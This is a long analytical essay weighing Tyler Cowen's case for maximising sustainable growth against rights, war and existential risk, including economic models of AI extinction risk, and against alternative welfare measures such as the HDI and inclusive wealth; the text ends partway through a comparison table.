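In 1750 slavery was legal in most of the world. Britain ended it in most of its empire in the 1830s, the United States in 1865 and Brazil in 1888. In 1981 Mauritania became the last country to abolish it. The gain hasn't been perfectly secure. France abolished slavery in its colonies in 1794, but Napoleon restored it in 1802. Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union forced millions of people to work, and millions are still illegally forced to work today. But no government now openly defends the right to own people, and a return to widespread legal slavery seems very unlikely.

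A gain like this lasts much as an invention does and benefits every later generation. If welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, a lasting increase in the level of output, without faster growth, has no advantage over such a gain.

Abolition also shows how an output target can mislead. The economic historians Roger Ransom and Richard Sutch estimated that freed people in the American South supplied about a third less labour per person than they had as slaves, since they could now rest, look after their children and send them to school. GDP counts the lost cotton but not the value of the time they gained. Wealth Plus would count the leisure, and Cowen would in any case rule out slavery as a violation of rights.

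### Does growth make people more tolerant?

Growth might bring these goods without anyone aiming at them. In *Economic Growth and the Moral Society*, Benjamin Friedman argues that rising incomes make people more tolerant. He accepts that people soon get used to higher incomes, so growth may not make them happier. They judge how well they are doing against their own past and against other people. When incomes are rising, most people are better off than they used to be and worry less about staying ahead of their neighbours, so they are readier to accept immigrants, minorities and help for the poor. When incomes stagnate, people become more defensive.

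For Friedman, tolerance depends on whether living standards are rising, not just on how high they are. This is awkward for an output maximiser, because most successful reforms raise the level of output without permanently raising its growth rate. A reform that speeds up growth for ten years would make people more tolerant for about ten years, after which they would get used to being richer. Friedman also means growth that reaches a clear majority of people, which GDP per person doesn't measure.

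Most of Friedman's evidence comes from the history of the United States and western Europe. The New Deal, which he counts as moral progress, is a large exception because it came out of the Great Depression. The blog Thinking Out Aloud (2009) notes that he admits the difficulty. It suggests that fear of unemployment explains his examples better than slow growth does.

The evidence on democracy fits only half of Friedman's argument. Acemoglu and colleagues found that a country's level of output doesn't affect whether it becomes democratic, and that temporary drops in output make the change more likely. But output has some effect on whether a democracy breaks down. Friedman gives an example of economic failure bringing freedom in *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007), where he writes that the Soviet Union fell partly because its people realised how far behind the West they were, with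 living standards in 1990 only a third of America's. China has since had one of the longest booms in history, but Nord and colleagues still place it in their least free category.

The United States is harder to interpret. Nord and colleagues report that its democracy score has fallen back to its 1965 level, although output per person is about three times what it was then. Friedman could reply that gains for ordinary workers have been slow since the 1970s. Either way, a high level of output was not enough to protect American democracy.

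### Would human rights protect these goods?

Cowen maximises growth only within the limits of human rights, so he could say that his principle already protects whatever matters most here. It would certainly rule out slavery and torture, and presumably jailing journalists. But he doesn't list the rights, and some important cases depend on which ones he includes. Unless he includes a right to vote, for example, his principle would allow a well-run dictatorship that respected people's other rights and made them richer.

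Even a generous list of rights would leave gaps. Nobody has a right to live among trusting neighbours, and Cowen opposes redistribution that slows growth, so equality is protected only as far as it helps the economy. Democracy also depends on arrangements that are not individual rights. A legislature can gradually vote away its powers without violating anybody's rights. According to Nord and colleagues, the US Congress's score for holding the president in check fell by a third in 2025, while elections remained as sound as before.

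Rights of this kind also restrict what a government may do without requiring it to build anything. A government that never censors anyone has respected free speech, even if it spends nothing on the courts that would protect speech from the next government. Cowen would want it to pay for those courts, since he thinks good institutions are the best investment in the distant future. But his argument is based on growth, so it supports only the institutions that growth needs.

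## How should the risk of war and collapse weigh against growth?

A large enough war or an engineered plague could end growth. Cowen wants growth to be sustainable, so in principle his target already accounts for such dangers. But a government that adopts it still has to judge whether growth makes catastrophe more or less likely, and how much growth to give up for safety when the two conflict. An existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, would be the worst case because no later generation could make up the loss.

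### Poor societies and cheap weapons

Cowen's main reason for thinking growth brings safety is national defence. In the Conversations with Tyler interview, he told Wiblin that if a society stays poor, a stronger and probably nastier one will take it over. Other societies collapsed because they were too poor to cope with drought or failing farms. He thinks this still applies. If the United States stopped growing, he expects many free countries would fall or become unfree, and Americans would have less to spend protecting the world from an asteroid.

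Wiblin agreed that stagnation would be dangerous, but doubted that more growth always brings more safety. He suggested that a country might need only enough growth to keep people hopeful, and that going from 4 to 8 per cent a year might not make it more stable. Cowen replied that the United States was growing at only 2.7 per cent during a strong recovery, so it was far from growing too fast.

Another weakness of the argument from defence is that a country's safety from conquest depends on its strength relative to its enemies. If every country grows twice as fast, none is better protected against the others, and all of them can afford more destructive weapons. Fear of conquest therefore gives each country a reason to want growth for itself, but it is a much weaker reason to want growth for the world as a whole, which Cowen considers the relevant unit.

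Wiblin's example was the Soviet Union, which industrialised rapidly under Stalin. Cowen considers that growth a huge benefit because it enabled the Soviets to stop the Nazis. But it also helped Stalin get nuclear weapons by 1949, when nobody could know whether the standoff with the United States would stay peaceful. Cowen accepts that the people who expected another nuclear war soon after 1945 may have been right about the odds, and that the world may have been lucky to avoid one.

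He worries most that destructive power will become cheaper and easier to carry. He is uneasy even about better batteries, which would help store green energy but might also power weapons that one person could carry. He once asked friends to imagine that anyone could destroy any city by willing it for five minutes. He doesn't know how long it would be before somebody did, but he thinks nobody should be optimistic. He expects the yearly risk of extinction to rise over the next century.

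In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Tyler Cowen*, host Dwarkesh Patel suggested a more hopeful view he had heard from the physicist David Deutsch. Free societies innovate faster than their enemies, so they should find defences before their enemies find ways to destroy them. Cowen answered that destroying things takes far fewer resources than building them. He also thinks the most likely cause of such destruction is a reckless general or a faulty missile warning, and innovating faster than one's enemies does little to prevent either.

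Even so, Cowen doesn't want to slow growth. Suppose we thought it 70 per cent likely that only living as simply as Tolkien's hobbits could save the world from nuclear war. He thinks we still couldn't bring about that way of life without brutal totalitarianism, which might make the war come sooner. He would rather improve early-warning systems and make nuclear forces safer.

Wiblin also worried that technology is advancing faster than the institutions that have to control it. Cowen thinks the opposite. He guesses that if the world economy grows by 4.8 per cent in a year, about one point comes from new technology and most of the rest from better management and institutions, especially in countries like China and India. That may be a fair account of growth, but it is a weak answer to Wiblin, because better-run factories don't make a missile launch less likely.

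### What the record of war shows

The best-known evidence that falling incomes cause civil war is a 2004 study of 41 African countries by Edward Miguel, Shanker Satyanath and Ernest Sergenti. Poverty and war can each cause the other, so they isolated the effect of income by using rainfall, which affects farmers' incomes but isn't affected by war. They found that when growth fell by five percentage points, the chance of civil conflict in the following year rose by about half. One likely reason is that young men with little work have less to lose by joining a rebellion.

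Antonio Ciccone objected in 2011 that rainfall tends to return to normal after a wet year, so a fall in rainfall isn't necessarily a drought. He traced the original result to unusually wet conditions two years before the conflicts, and in newer data he found no link between rainfall and conflict. The evidence from prices is stronger. Oeindrila Dube and Juan Vargas found that when the price of coffee fell in the 1990s, violence rose in the parts of Colombia that grow it, where many people depend on coffee for wages. But in the oil regions, violence rose when the price of oil rose, because there was more revenue to fight over.

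Growth that raises ordinary people's wages probably makes civil war less likely. That is a real benefit, but civil wars in poor countries are unlikely to end civilisation. A war between great powers might end it, and the great powers already have the money to fight one.

Trade could make such wars less likely, since a country that attacks its customers loses their business. In 2008 Philippe Martin, Thierry Mayer and Mathias Thoenig found that two countries are less likely to fight if they trade a lot with each other, but more likely to if they trade a lot with other countries, because each then depends less on the other. Growth usually increases both kinds of trade, so its overall effect on peace is unclear.

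Mark Harrison and Nikolaus Wolf reached a gloomier conclusion in *The Frequency of Wars* (2012). They counted conflicts between pairs of countries from 1870 to 2001 and found that the number rose by about 2 per cent a year. They argue that growth has made destructive power cheaper and that modern states can tax and borrow more, so countries can afford more wars even if they want fewer.

Kristian Skrede Gleditsch and Steve Pickering replied that many of these conflicts were only threats or shows of force, and that wars in the usual sense have become less frequent. The number of countries also rose from 47 to 187 over the period, so the number of possible pairs rose from 1,081 to 17,391, or about 16 times. Growth of 2 per cent a year for 131 years multiplies the number of conflicts by about 13. The average pair was therefore slightly less likely to be in conflict at the end than at the beginning.

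We can't learn much from either count about the largest wars, which matter most here. Cowen suspects that major wars are becoming rarer but that each is worse than the last, and he predicted on the Dwarkesh Podcast that a third world war "is going to be quite a doozy". Aaron Clauset's statistical study of wars between states since 1823 gives him some support. Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years before we could be confident that it wasn't just a lull.

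Even wars that civilisation survives are very expensive. In *The Price of War* (2024), Jonathan Federle and colleagues estimated that a major war lowers output by about 30 per cent within five years in the country where it is fought, and by about 10 per cent in nearby countries. A country with a 1 per cent chance each year of such a war on its soil would therefore lose an average of 0.3 per cent of its output each year. If the losses last, as they often do after crises, halving the risk is worth as much as an extra 0.15 percentage points of growth. This estimate may be too high, since West Germany and Japan recovered quickly after 1945, but someone who cares only about output still has a strong reason to prevent war.

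### A year sooner or a point safer

That reasoning treats war as a loss of output, but extinction would also take away all the years that would have followed. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003), a philosopher then at Oxford, showed how large that loss could be. He starts with an apparent argument for speed. If people could one day settle the roughly ten trillion stars of our supercluster of galaxies, with ten billion people around each, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion possible lives.

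Bostrom argues that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should focus on reducing the risk of existential catastrophe rather than speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions are unlikely to change when we settle them by more than a few decades. One per cent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

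The argument holds even if people never settle other galaxies. Suppose civilisation eventually reaches a level at which every year is worth the same. If it would last 800 years barring extinction, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 8 years on average. Bringing all progress forward by a year replaces a poorer year now with one more year at the high level, so it is worth about one year at most.

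| How long civilisation would otherwise last | Value of one point less risk | Value of progress a year sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 800 years | 8 years | About 1 year |
| 10,000 years | 100 years | About 1 year |
| 1 million years | 10,000 years | About 1 year |

Over an 800-year horizon, a government could reasonably choose growth over a one-percentage-point reduction in risk if growth would bring progress forward by nine years. Over a million-year horizon, growth would have to bring progress forward by more than 10,000 years, which is plainly impossible.

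Nobody knows which row we are in, but that uncertainty also favours safety. The blog Applied Divinity Studies made this point against Cowen in a review he quotes in *The Moral Foundations of Progress* on Marginal Revolution. The review gives equal chances to three futures, in which humanity lasts up to 100 years, up to 1,000 years, or at least a million years. The average is then more than 330,000 years, nearly all of them from the third case. If the middle case were 99 per cent likely and the long one 1 per cent, the long one would still provide about 91 per cent of the expected years.

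The first of two good ways to resist this is to reject the idea that we should create as many good lives as possible. Bostrom considers people who care only about those who are alive now or who will exist anyway. For them, extinction is terrible mainly because it would cut an average of about 40 years from each living person's life, which makes it comparable to world poverty and disease. If new technology might also let people now alive live far longer, anyone who holds this view has a reason to want it before those people die of old age. Cowen can't easily use this reply, because his case for growth depends on counting people who aren't yet born.

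The other reply concerns later risks. The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper Harris (2023) explains in *Summary*, points out that surviving this century is worth less if the next one is just as dangerous. If the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century, cutting this century's risk to 19 per cent is worth only about five years, since civilisation would probably end within a few centuries anyway. Removing one percentage point of risk is worth thousands of years only if the danger is high now and very low later. Many people who worry about extinction believe this, but they need an argument for it.

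### Cowen's shorter horizon

Cowen accepts that his argument depends on how long civilisation will last. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, he explained that growth has no time to compound if the horizon is very short, and that people care only about safety if it is very long. He had once guessed, half in jest, that civilisation has another 700 or 800 years, with war the most likely cause of its end. He also doubts that people will ever settle other galaxies.

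His estimates vary widely. He told Wiblin that there is at least a 10 per cent chance of a violent collapse within a thousand years. If the chance is exactly 10 per cent and the yearly risk is constant, civilisation should last about 9,500 years on average. An average of 800 years implies a 71 per cent chance of collapse within a thousand years. He also told Wiblin that growth would still matter most if everything were likely to end in ten thousand years. But in the simple example above, one percentage point of risk would then be worth a hundred years of progress.

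The simple example is a little unfair to Cowen, because he wants to raise the growth rate permanently, not just bring progress forward by a year. A fuller calculation needs a way to compare money with life. Suppose that a year of life today is worth six times what a person consumes in it, that welfare rises with the logarithm of consumption, and that consumption grows by 2 per cent a year. Welfare per person then rises from 6 units a year now to 22 units a year after 800 years. If the population is constant, this adds up to 11,200 units per person over the whole period. The table shows what several changes would add over that time.

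| Change | Welfare added | Equivalent cut in extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| One point less risk of extinction now | 112 | 1 point |
| All progress a year sooner | 16 | 0.14 points |
| Output 10 per cent higher throughout | 76 | 0.7 points |
| Growth of 2.1 instead of 2 per cent throughout | 320 | 2.9 points |

As Cowen claims, a lasting rise in the growth rate can be worth more over 800 years than a substantial cut in the risk of extinction. But few policies seem to raise growth permanently, and this calculation assumes that output grows to several million times its present size. A reform that raised output by 10 per cent without changing its growth rate would be a great success, but it would be worth less than cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point.

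Suppose that civilisation lasts a million years but growth stops after 800 years, when there is nothing useful left to invent. Cutting the risk by one point is then worth about 220,000 units. Bringing progress forward by a year still adds only 16, and a reform that raises output by 10 per cent but only makes growth end sooner adds about 76. If the reform also left people 10 per cent richer after growth had stopped, it would add about 95,000. The length of the future therefore counts against growth only if faster growth leads to the same final level of output. That is probably true of most reforms, since the final level would depend on what is physically possible and not on tax policy in the 2020s.

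Cowen's strongest reply is that reasoning about such remote possibilities resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny chance of an infinite reward outweighs everything else. He thinks something has gone wrong if space travel becomes the only thing that matters. This objection is reasonable when the chance is one in a trillion, but less convincing when it is 1 per cent.

Cowen's estimate that war will probably end civilisation within 800 years is a good reason to give safety less weight only if little can be done about the risk. If people could reduce the yearly risk of such a war and keep it low, civilisation should last longer, so how long it lasts depends partly on policy.

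Wiblin argued that many people already earn money by making the economy grow, while far fewer work on preventing a war between great powers, so one more person working on prevention should make a bigger difference. Cowen replied that nuclear weapons are always his number one issue, but that he doesn't know what someone who set out to prevent nuclear war would actually do, whereas most people can do something to raise growth. Each argument seems right for some individuals, depending on their talents. A government has less excuse for neglecting the risk of war, because it can negotiate with its rivals and replace unreliable warning systems.

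### Dourado's gamble

Eli Dourado asked Cowen how much risk a growth-maximising society should accept. His example was an action with an even chance of tripling the world's wealth or destroying civilisation. It would raise wealth by 50 per cent on average, an enormous return, but Dourado expected Cowen to refuse it.

Dourado suggested two rules that would explain the refusal. Society could reject any gamble that might end civilisation, and otherwise maximise average gains. Taken literally, the first rule would ban any experiment with a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster, and perhaps all scientific progress. Society could instead build risk aversion into Wealth Plus, but somebody would then have to choose how strong it should be. Dourado added that we might take more risks if we learned that the universe has many other civilisations, because losing ours would then be a smaller loss overall.

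Cowen answered in *Replies on Civilization, Existential Risks, and Utility* that he places "special weight on the costs of extinction" rather than maximising the expected value of civilisation. He would refuse to play double or nothing with the galaxy even with a 51 per cent chance of winning.

Dourado's gamble can be rejected without giving any special weight to catastrophe. If a year of life is worth 6 units and welfare is logarithmic in consumption, tripling everyone's consumption raises welfare only from 6 to about 7.1. That gain would justify at most a 15 per cent chance of destruction, and the gamble carries a 50 per cent chance.

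The galaxy bet is harder because winning doubles everything of value, not just wealth. Someone who maximises expected value should keep accepting it. After ten wins, civilisation would be 1,024 times as good, but the chance of getting that far would be only about 1 in 840. Cowen is surely right to refuse. But he doesn't say how large the special weight should be, and the larger it is, the more growth his principle requires giving up for safety.

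His more practical reply is that good institutions are the best way to get both growth and stability, so the two seldom conflict in real decisions. He admits that they sometimes will, and that his book offers no solution for those cases. The argument is a fair defence of spending on honest courts and competent civil servants. It is less useful when a government is deciding whether to allow dangerous research on viruses, which may be the kind of decision that matters most.

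### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

So far, we have assumed that civilisation will end on a fixed date or faces a risk that growth doesn't affect. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord showed that the value of faster progress depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose everything arrives a year sooner. If an asteroid will end civilisation on a certain date, people get one more year at the highest level, as in the examples above. In the 800-year calculation, that adds 16 units per person.

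But if civilisation will end because somebody invents a weapon it can't survive, that invention also arrives a year sooner. People then go through the same stages of history in one year less. In the same calculation, the loss is 6 units, the value of one year at today's level. So a general speed-up can be harmful even if it doesn't make catastrophe more likely. Ord concludes that we should either find out much more about how progress affects extinction or try to change the kind of progress we make rather than its speed.

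Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, are more favourable to speed. Some technologies, such as nuclear weapons, are dangerous for as long as they exist without adequate safeguards. Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner call this state risk. If later inventions will make the world safe, people should want to reach them quickly. The chance that civilisation survives for ever is

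survival = e^(−X)

where X is the sum of the yearly risks. If each stage of technology carries a certain risk per year, moving through it faster means fewer years of danger, so X falls. Stopping at a dangerous stage is the worst choice, since even a small yearly risk eventually becomes a near certainty.

The danger may instead come from developing something new, as when a laboratory first makes a deadlier virus. In their model of this transition risk,

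risk per year = pace^ζ × danger of the technology

where ζ measures how strongly the risk depends on the pace of progress. If ζ is 0, only the technology people already have is dangerous. If ζ is 1, each invention carries a fixed risk however soon it arrives. If ζ is greater than 1, developing things quickly is more dangerous than developing them one at a time.

Suppose the world needs 100 years at the present pace to get through a dangerous stage, and faces a 0.2 per cent risk of collapse each year. Here is its chance of survival at different speeds.

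| ζ | Half the present pace | Present pace | Twice the present pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67% | 82% | 90% |
| 1 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| 2 | 90% | 82% | 67% |

Whether the model supports faster or slower growth therefore depends on a number that nobody has measured. Real risks are probably a mixture of both kinds. In that case, the safest growth rate may be limited, but it is still above zero as long as there is some state risk, according to a passage that 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) quotes from the newest version of the paper. According to the December 2025 abstract, the safest rate "may easily be high".

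That is good evidence against stopping progress altogether, but it doesn't show that today's growth is too slow, because the safest rate could be above zero and still below today's. Speed also has no benefit if the risks never fall far enough for X to be finite, since catastrophe is then certain eventually.

### Would a richer world buy more safety?

For X to be finite, something has to make the world much safer. Aschenbrenner, in *Existential Risk and Growth*, an earlier draft that he wrote alone, argued that growth itself could do so. In his model, roughly,

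risk per year = constant × consumption^ε ÷ safety^β

where ε measures how much risk rises as people consume more, and β how much it falls as they spend more on safety. If β is larger, risk falls even when consumption and safety grow together. If ε is somewhat larger, civilisation can survive only by moving a growing share of its resources into safety. If ε is much larger, even that isn't enough, and catastrophe is unavoidable.

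In the middle case, a rich society should want to make that change. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their lives, and they have more to lose by dying. Risk might therefore rise while a country industrialises and later fall, as some kinds of pollution did. Faster growth would take the world through the dangerous period sooner. As *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) puts it, every year brings some risk that we destroy ourselves, so it may be worth getting rich quickly enough to "pivot hard to safety".

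There is some evidence that people buy more safety as they get richer. Americans spent about 5 per cent of GDP on health care in 1960 and now spend about 18 per cent. But a better heart operation benefits the person who buys it, while preventing a pandemic benefits the whole world, so each country has a reason to let others pay for prevention, however rich it becomes.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume, in their more optimistic results, that a single planner chooses the best policy for everyone. They also give an example without this assumption, in which technology becomes more dangerous as it advances, while safety rules improve on a fixed timetable. Civilisation then has some chance of surviving for ever if technology advances slowly enough for the rules to eventually outpace the danger, but no chance if it advances too fast, because the risks accumulate without limit.

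Rivalry could produce something similar. In a discussion of the early draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a reader passes on the researcher Carl Shulman's objection that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. The United States and the Soviet Union both grew quickly in the 1950s and used some of the added wealth to build thousands of nuclear weapons.

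Thorstad raises a different objection, which Harris also covers. The model links risk to consumption, but the worst dangers probably depend on what people know how to make. A society could consume less and still know how to make a deadly virus. The later version with Trammell addresses this by making risk depend on technology, but it still relies on the richer society acting on its greater wish for safety.

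### Growth from AI

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, used the same comparison between consumption and life to ask how much danger people should accept for very fast growth. Charles Jones, whose theory of research makes most growth effects temporary, supposed that AI could raise consumption by 10 per cent a year but bring a 1 per cent chance of human extinction in each year of use. People can stop at any time and keep what they have gained. They should continue until

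value of a year of life ÷ yearly consumption = g ÷ p

where g is the growth rate and p is the yearly chance of extinction. Here g ÷ p is 10. Jones assumed that a year of life is now worth six times a year's consumption, so people should use the AI at first. As they get richer, they have more to lose and less to gain, and eventually they should stop. When they should do so depends on η, which measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls.

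| η | Years of use | Rise in consumption | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 40 | 55 times | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.6 times | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.3 times | 2% |

With logarithmic welfare, the best choice in the model is to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times as rich. If η is 2, the best choice is to stop using the AI after less than five years. And if the yearly risk is 2 per cent instead of 1, g ÷ p is only 5, so people shouldn't use the AI at all, whatever the value of η. Estimates of η and of the danger from AI are far too uncertain to rely on any one row of the table. But the table shows that someone can be enthusiastic about growth and still reject most of the risk if they think extra money matters less to rich people than the logarithm implies.

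Jones also considered growth so fast that consumption becomes practically unlimited. According to *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), he found that this justifies the risk only if welfare is close to logarithmic or people expect to live much longer. The reason is easy to see if η is 2. Welfare is then 6 units a year now and can never rise above 7, so unlimited wealth is worth at most a 14 per cent chance of extinction. If AI also doubled how long people live, the limit would rise to 57 per cent. (These figures leave out the growth that would happen without AI.)

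The higher limit makes sense only for people who care mainly about those now alive, such as Bostrom's second group. Living twice as long could offset a large risk to someone's own life, but it does much less to offset the loss of everyone who would have been born later, and Cowen counts those people fully.

Jones later worked out how much a society should pay to reduce the danger. The US government values preventing a death at more than $10 million. At that price, cutting everyone's risk of dying by one percentage point is worth over $100,000 per person, more than a year of American GDP per person. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* reports his estimate that it is worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year to avert catastrophic risk from AI. A principle that ranked growth above safety would reject such spending if it did not raise output, although the special weight Cowen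 gives to extinction should lead him to support it.

These calculations again assume that someone can decide for everyone when to stop. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms competing to build artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of what people can do. Above a certain market size, the firms keep racing even though the expected value of success is negative, because each fears that another will get there first. Giving each firm more resources always makes the technology arrive sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on whether the market is above or below that size. A society that wants more safety therefore can't rely on more money alone and has to change the firms' incentives too.

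## What could be maximised instead of output alone?

GDP doesn't fall just because a war becomes more likely or a country stops holding elections. GDP per person falls slightly when someone lives an extra year in retirement. Someone who objects to this could follow Cowen in maximising something but choose a different quantity. Any replacement needs a list of things to count and a weight for each, and most of the hard cases depend on the weights.

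### The trouble with Wealth Plus

Cowen's replacement, Wealth Plus, adds leisure, household production and the environment to GDP. Some of these have a usable price. The economist William Nordhaus gives the example of a load of family laundry that takes $1 for soap and the washing machine and $20 for an hour of someone's time. GDP counts only the $1, while Wealth Plus would count all $21.

A policy's effect on Wealth Plus can depend entirely on the dollar value given to leisure. Suppose a law gives each worker 90 more hours off a year, and each therefore produces $3,600 less. Wealth Plus falls by $900 per worker if an hour of leisure is worth $30, but rises by $900 if it is worth $50. Whatley, in *Is Growth Moral?*, objects that Cowen gives no principle for ranking the parts of Wealth Plus, so a society might maximise it by turning every gain in productivity into shorter hours. A blog review,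 Saverocity's *Book Review Stubborn Attachments Growth and Welfare*, makes a similar objection about nature. Two people who disagree about how much a wetland matters will calculate different totals, so Wealth Plus can't settle their argument.

Market prices also depend on who has the money. *Be Careful About a Stubborn Attachment to Growth* describes a policy that leads the economy to produce one fewer $50 million private jet a year but $30 million more housing. Output falls by $20 million, yet the policy may create more real value, because a dollar usually matters more to people who need housing than to a jet buyer.

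Wealth Plus therefore faces a dilemma. If it includes only leisure, housework and clean air, valued at close to market prices, economists can calculate it and test whether it improves lives, but it misses political freedom, trust and much of the value of health. If it includes everything that matters, "maximise Wealth Plus" means little more than "do whatever is best", and output no longer has a special place. Cowen moves towards the broad version when he counts health benefits, as he did for Kerala. Comment's reviewer noticed that he later seems to add positive rights (rights to receive something) without explaining who decides what belongs.

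A broader measure may also grow more slowly. Suppose leisure and clean air make up 40 of every 100 units of Wealth Plus today and never increase, while output makes up the other 60 and grows by 2 per cent a year. Wealth Plus then grows by 1.2 per cent in the first year. After a century, output is 7.2 times its original size and Wealth Plus is 4.7 times its original size.

Cowen could avoid the dilemma by publishing a list and a set of prices before looking at the results. Other economists have done this, though their measures have problems of their own.

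### The Human Development Index

The best-known rival to GDP is the Human Development Index (HDI), which the Pakistani economist Mahbub ul Haq launched at the United Nations in 1990 with help from Amartya Sen. In its present form, it combines three scores that run from 0 to 1:

HDI = (health × education × income)^(1/3)

health = (life expectancy − 20) / 65

income = ln(income per person / 100) / ln(750)

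The education score is the average of two fractions: the years of school that adults have had, divided by 15, and the years that a child starting school can expect, divided by 18. Because the formula multiplies the scores, one very low score pulls the whole index down.

A government that maximised its Human Development Index (HDI) would eventually have no reason to pursue growth. Each doubling of income adds the same amount to the income score until income reaches $75,000 per person, after which further increases add nothing. The health and education scores are capped too, so the index can't grow at a compound rate for long.

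The three scores have equal weight. The UN High-Level Expert Group on Beyond GDP, in *Counting What Counts* (2026), calls this kind of weighting transparent but "essentially arbitrary", since no theory or evidence shows that a unit of health is worth the same as a unit of education.

In 2012 the economist Martin Ravallion pointed out that the formula puts a very low value on life in poor countries. If income per person is Y and life expectancy is L, another year of life raises the index by as much as extra income of about

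Y × ln(Y / 100) / (L − 20)

The Human Development Index (HDI) treats an extra year of life expectancy as worth $58 of annual income per person in a country with an average income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 60. In a country with an average income of $60,000 and a life expectancy of 80, the figure is about $6,400. If life expectancy in the poorer country fell by a year, three years of income growth at 2 per cent would restore its HDI. *Be Careful About a Stubborn Attachment to Growth* suggests a version of the HDI that accounts for inequality, but it still gives equal weight to the scores for health, education and income.

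### Consumption, leisure and length of life

Charles Jones and another Stanford economist, Peter Klenow, tried to base the weights on what people would be willing to trade. In *Beyond GDP?* (2016), they imagine someone who is about to live as a random person in another country. They ask what fraction of American consumption would make life as a random American equally good. In simplified form, the answer is

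ln(fraction) = u × (L / L_US − 1) + ln(c / c_US) + leisure − ½ × (s² − s_US²)

L is life expectancy, c is average consumption, u is the value of a year of life in that country, and s² measures how unequal consumption is. The leisure term is positive if people there work less than Americans do. An increase in s² from 0.3 to 0.6 is as bad as a 14 per cent cut in everyone's consumption.

In the mid-2000s, France's output per person was about 67 per cent of the American figure, but its welfare by this measure was about 92 per cent, because French people lived longer, worked fewer hours and shared consumption more equally. South Africa's output per person was 16 per cent of America's, but its welfare was only about 7 per cent, because many South Africans died young and consumption was extremely unequal.

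A government that adopted this measure would put much more effort into keeping people alive. In his work on AI, Jones assumed that a year of life in a rich country is worth six times what a person consumes in that year. On that assumption, raising life expectancy from 80 to 81 is worth as much as raising everyone's consumption by about 8 per cent, which would take nearly four years at 2 per cent growth.

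Ravallion's criticism still applies to this measure. With logarithmic utility, in a country with one sixtieth of that consumption and a life expectancy of 60, another year of life is worth only about 3 per cent more consumption, or some $30 a year. People who live on $1,000 a year can't give up much money for anything, so any measure that converts life into money will reflect their poverty. Such a measure is a bad way to decide whose lives to save, though it can help a poor country decide what to buy.

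### Counting what a country owns

Jones and Klenow describe how well people live now. A country can keep that up for some time by using up its forests, soil and oil. In papers published in 2004 and 2012, Kenneth Arrow, the Cambridge economist Partha Dasgupta and several co-authors proposed measuring the stocks that future well-being depends on:

inclusive wealth = a × produced capital + b × human capital + c × natural capital

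Here a, b and c are shadow prices. A stock's shadow price is the amount that one more unit of it would add to well-being, now and in all later years. It can differ greatly from the market price. A standing forest, for example, prevents floods, but nobody pays for that protection. If inclusive wealth per person doesn't fall, the country is leaving the next generation at least as well equipped as this one.

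Suppose a country fells a forest worth $150 million standing and sells the timber for $100 million. GDP rises by up to $100 million, whatever happens to the money. If people spend it on imported cars and holidays, inclusive wealth falls by nearly $150 million. If the government spends it on schools that are worth what they cost, inclusive wealth falls by $50 million. The schools would have to be worth one and a half times their cost to keep inclusive wealth from falling.

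The 2012 paper applied this to data from five countries in the late 1990s. In the United States, China, Brazil and India, gains in human capital more than made up for the loss of natural resources, but in Venezuela they did not. World GDP grew in almost every year between 1992 and 2014. In a 2021 review for the British Treasury, Dasgupta reported that over the same period the world's produced capital per person doubled and its human capital per person rose by about 13 per cent, while its natural capital per person fell by nearly 40 per cent.

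Adding the stocks together assumes that one can replace another. The UN group warns of a "sustainability mirage", in which gains in machines and graduates hide the loss of something essential. In theory, the shadow price of a forest should rise steeply as forests become scarce, so the total would reflect the loss, but nobody can observe a shadow price. Fenichel, Obst and Wentland (2024), in *Minding Ps and Qs of Natural Capital Accounting*, call the change in real wealth a leading candidate for a headline measure of sustainability, but the first question they raise is which kind of price to use.

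The value of natural assets also depends on the discount rate. At a rate of 5 per cent, a forest that provides the same benefit every year forever is worth 1.6 times as much as a machine that provides that benefit for 20 years and then breaks. At 1 per cent, the forest is worth 5.5 times as much. Anyone who shares Cowen's dislike of discounting should therefore value natural assets that renew themselves highly.

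Inclusive wealth is better as a warning sign than as a target. A government that wanted wealth to grow as fast as possible would make people save and study all the time and consume hardly anything. But a government that maximised economic growth could monitor inclusive wealth and treat a fall in it as evidence that the growth wasn't sustainable. That would give "sustainable", Cowen's vaguest term, a fairly definite meaning.

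### Why a measure of wealth misses war

War reduces inclusive wealth by destroying buildings and killing people. But a country could double its risk of nuclear war without losing any factories or forests, so its inclusive wealth need not fall before a war starts. It might even rise, because missiles and bunkers count as produced capital.

A perfect set of shadow prices would solve this problem. If everything might be destroyed, every asset is worth less, because it may not last long enough to provide its later benefits. For an asset with a constant yearly benefit,

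shadow price = yearly benefit / (discount rate + yearly risk of collapse)

At a discount rate of 1 per cent and a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the asset is worth 50 years of benefits. Halving the risk raises this to 67 years. A treaty that halved the risk would therefore raise the value of everything the country owns by a third, without adding to any of its stocks. But statisticians normally use market prices or hold prices constant, and neither method would pick up such a change.

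The table shows how four events would affect the measures as economists usually calculate them.

| Event | GDP per person | HDI | Jones and Klenow | Inclusive wealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retired people live a year longer | Falls slightly | Rises | Rises | Rises, if it counts health |
| Workers take longer holidays and earn less | Falls | Falls slightly | Rises if they value the time more | Little change |
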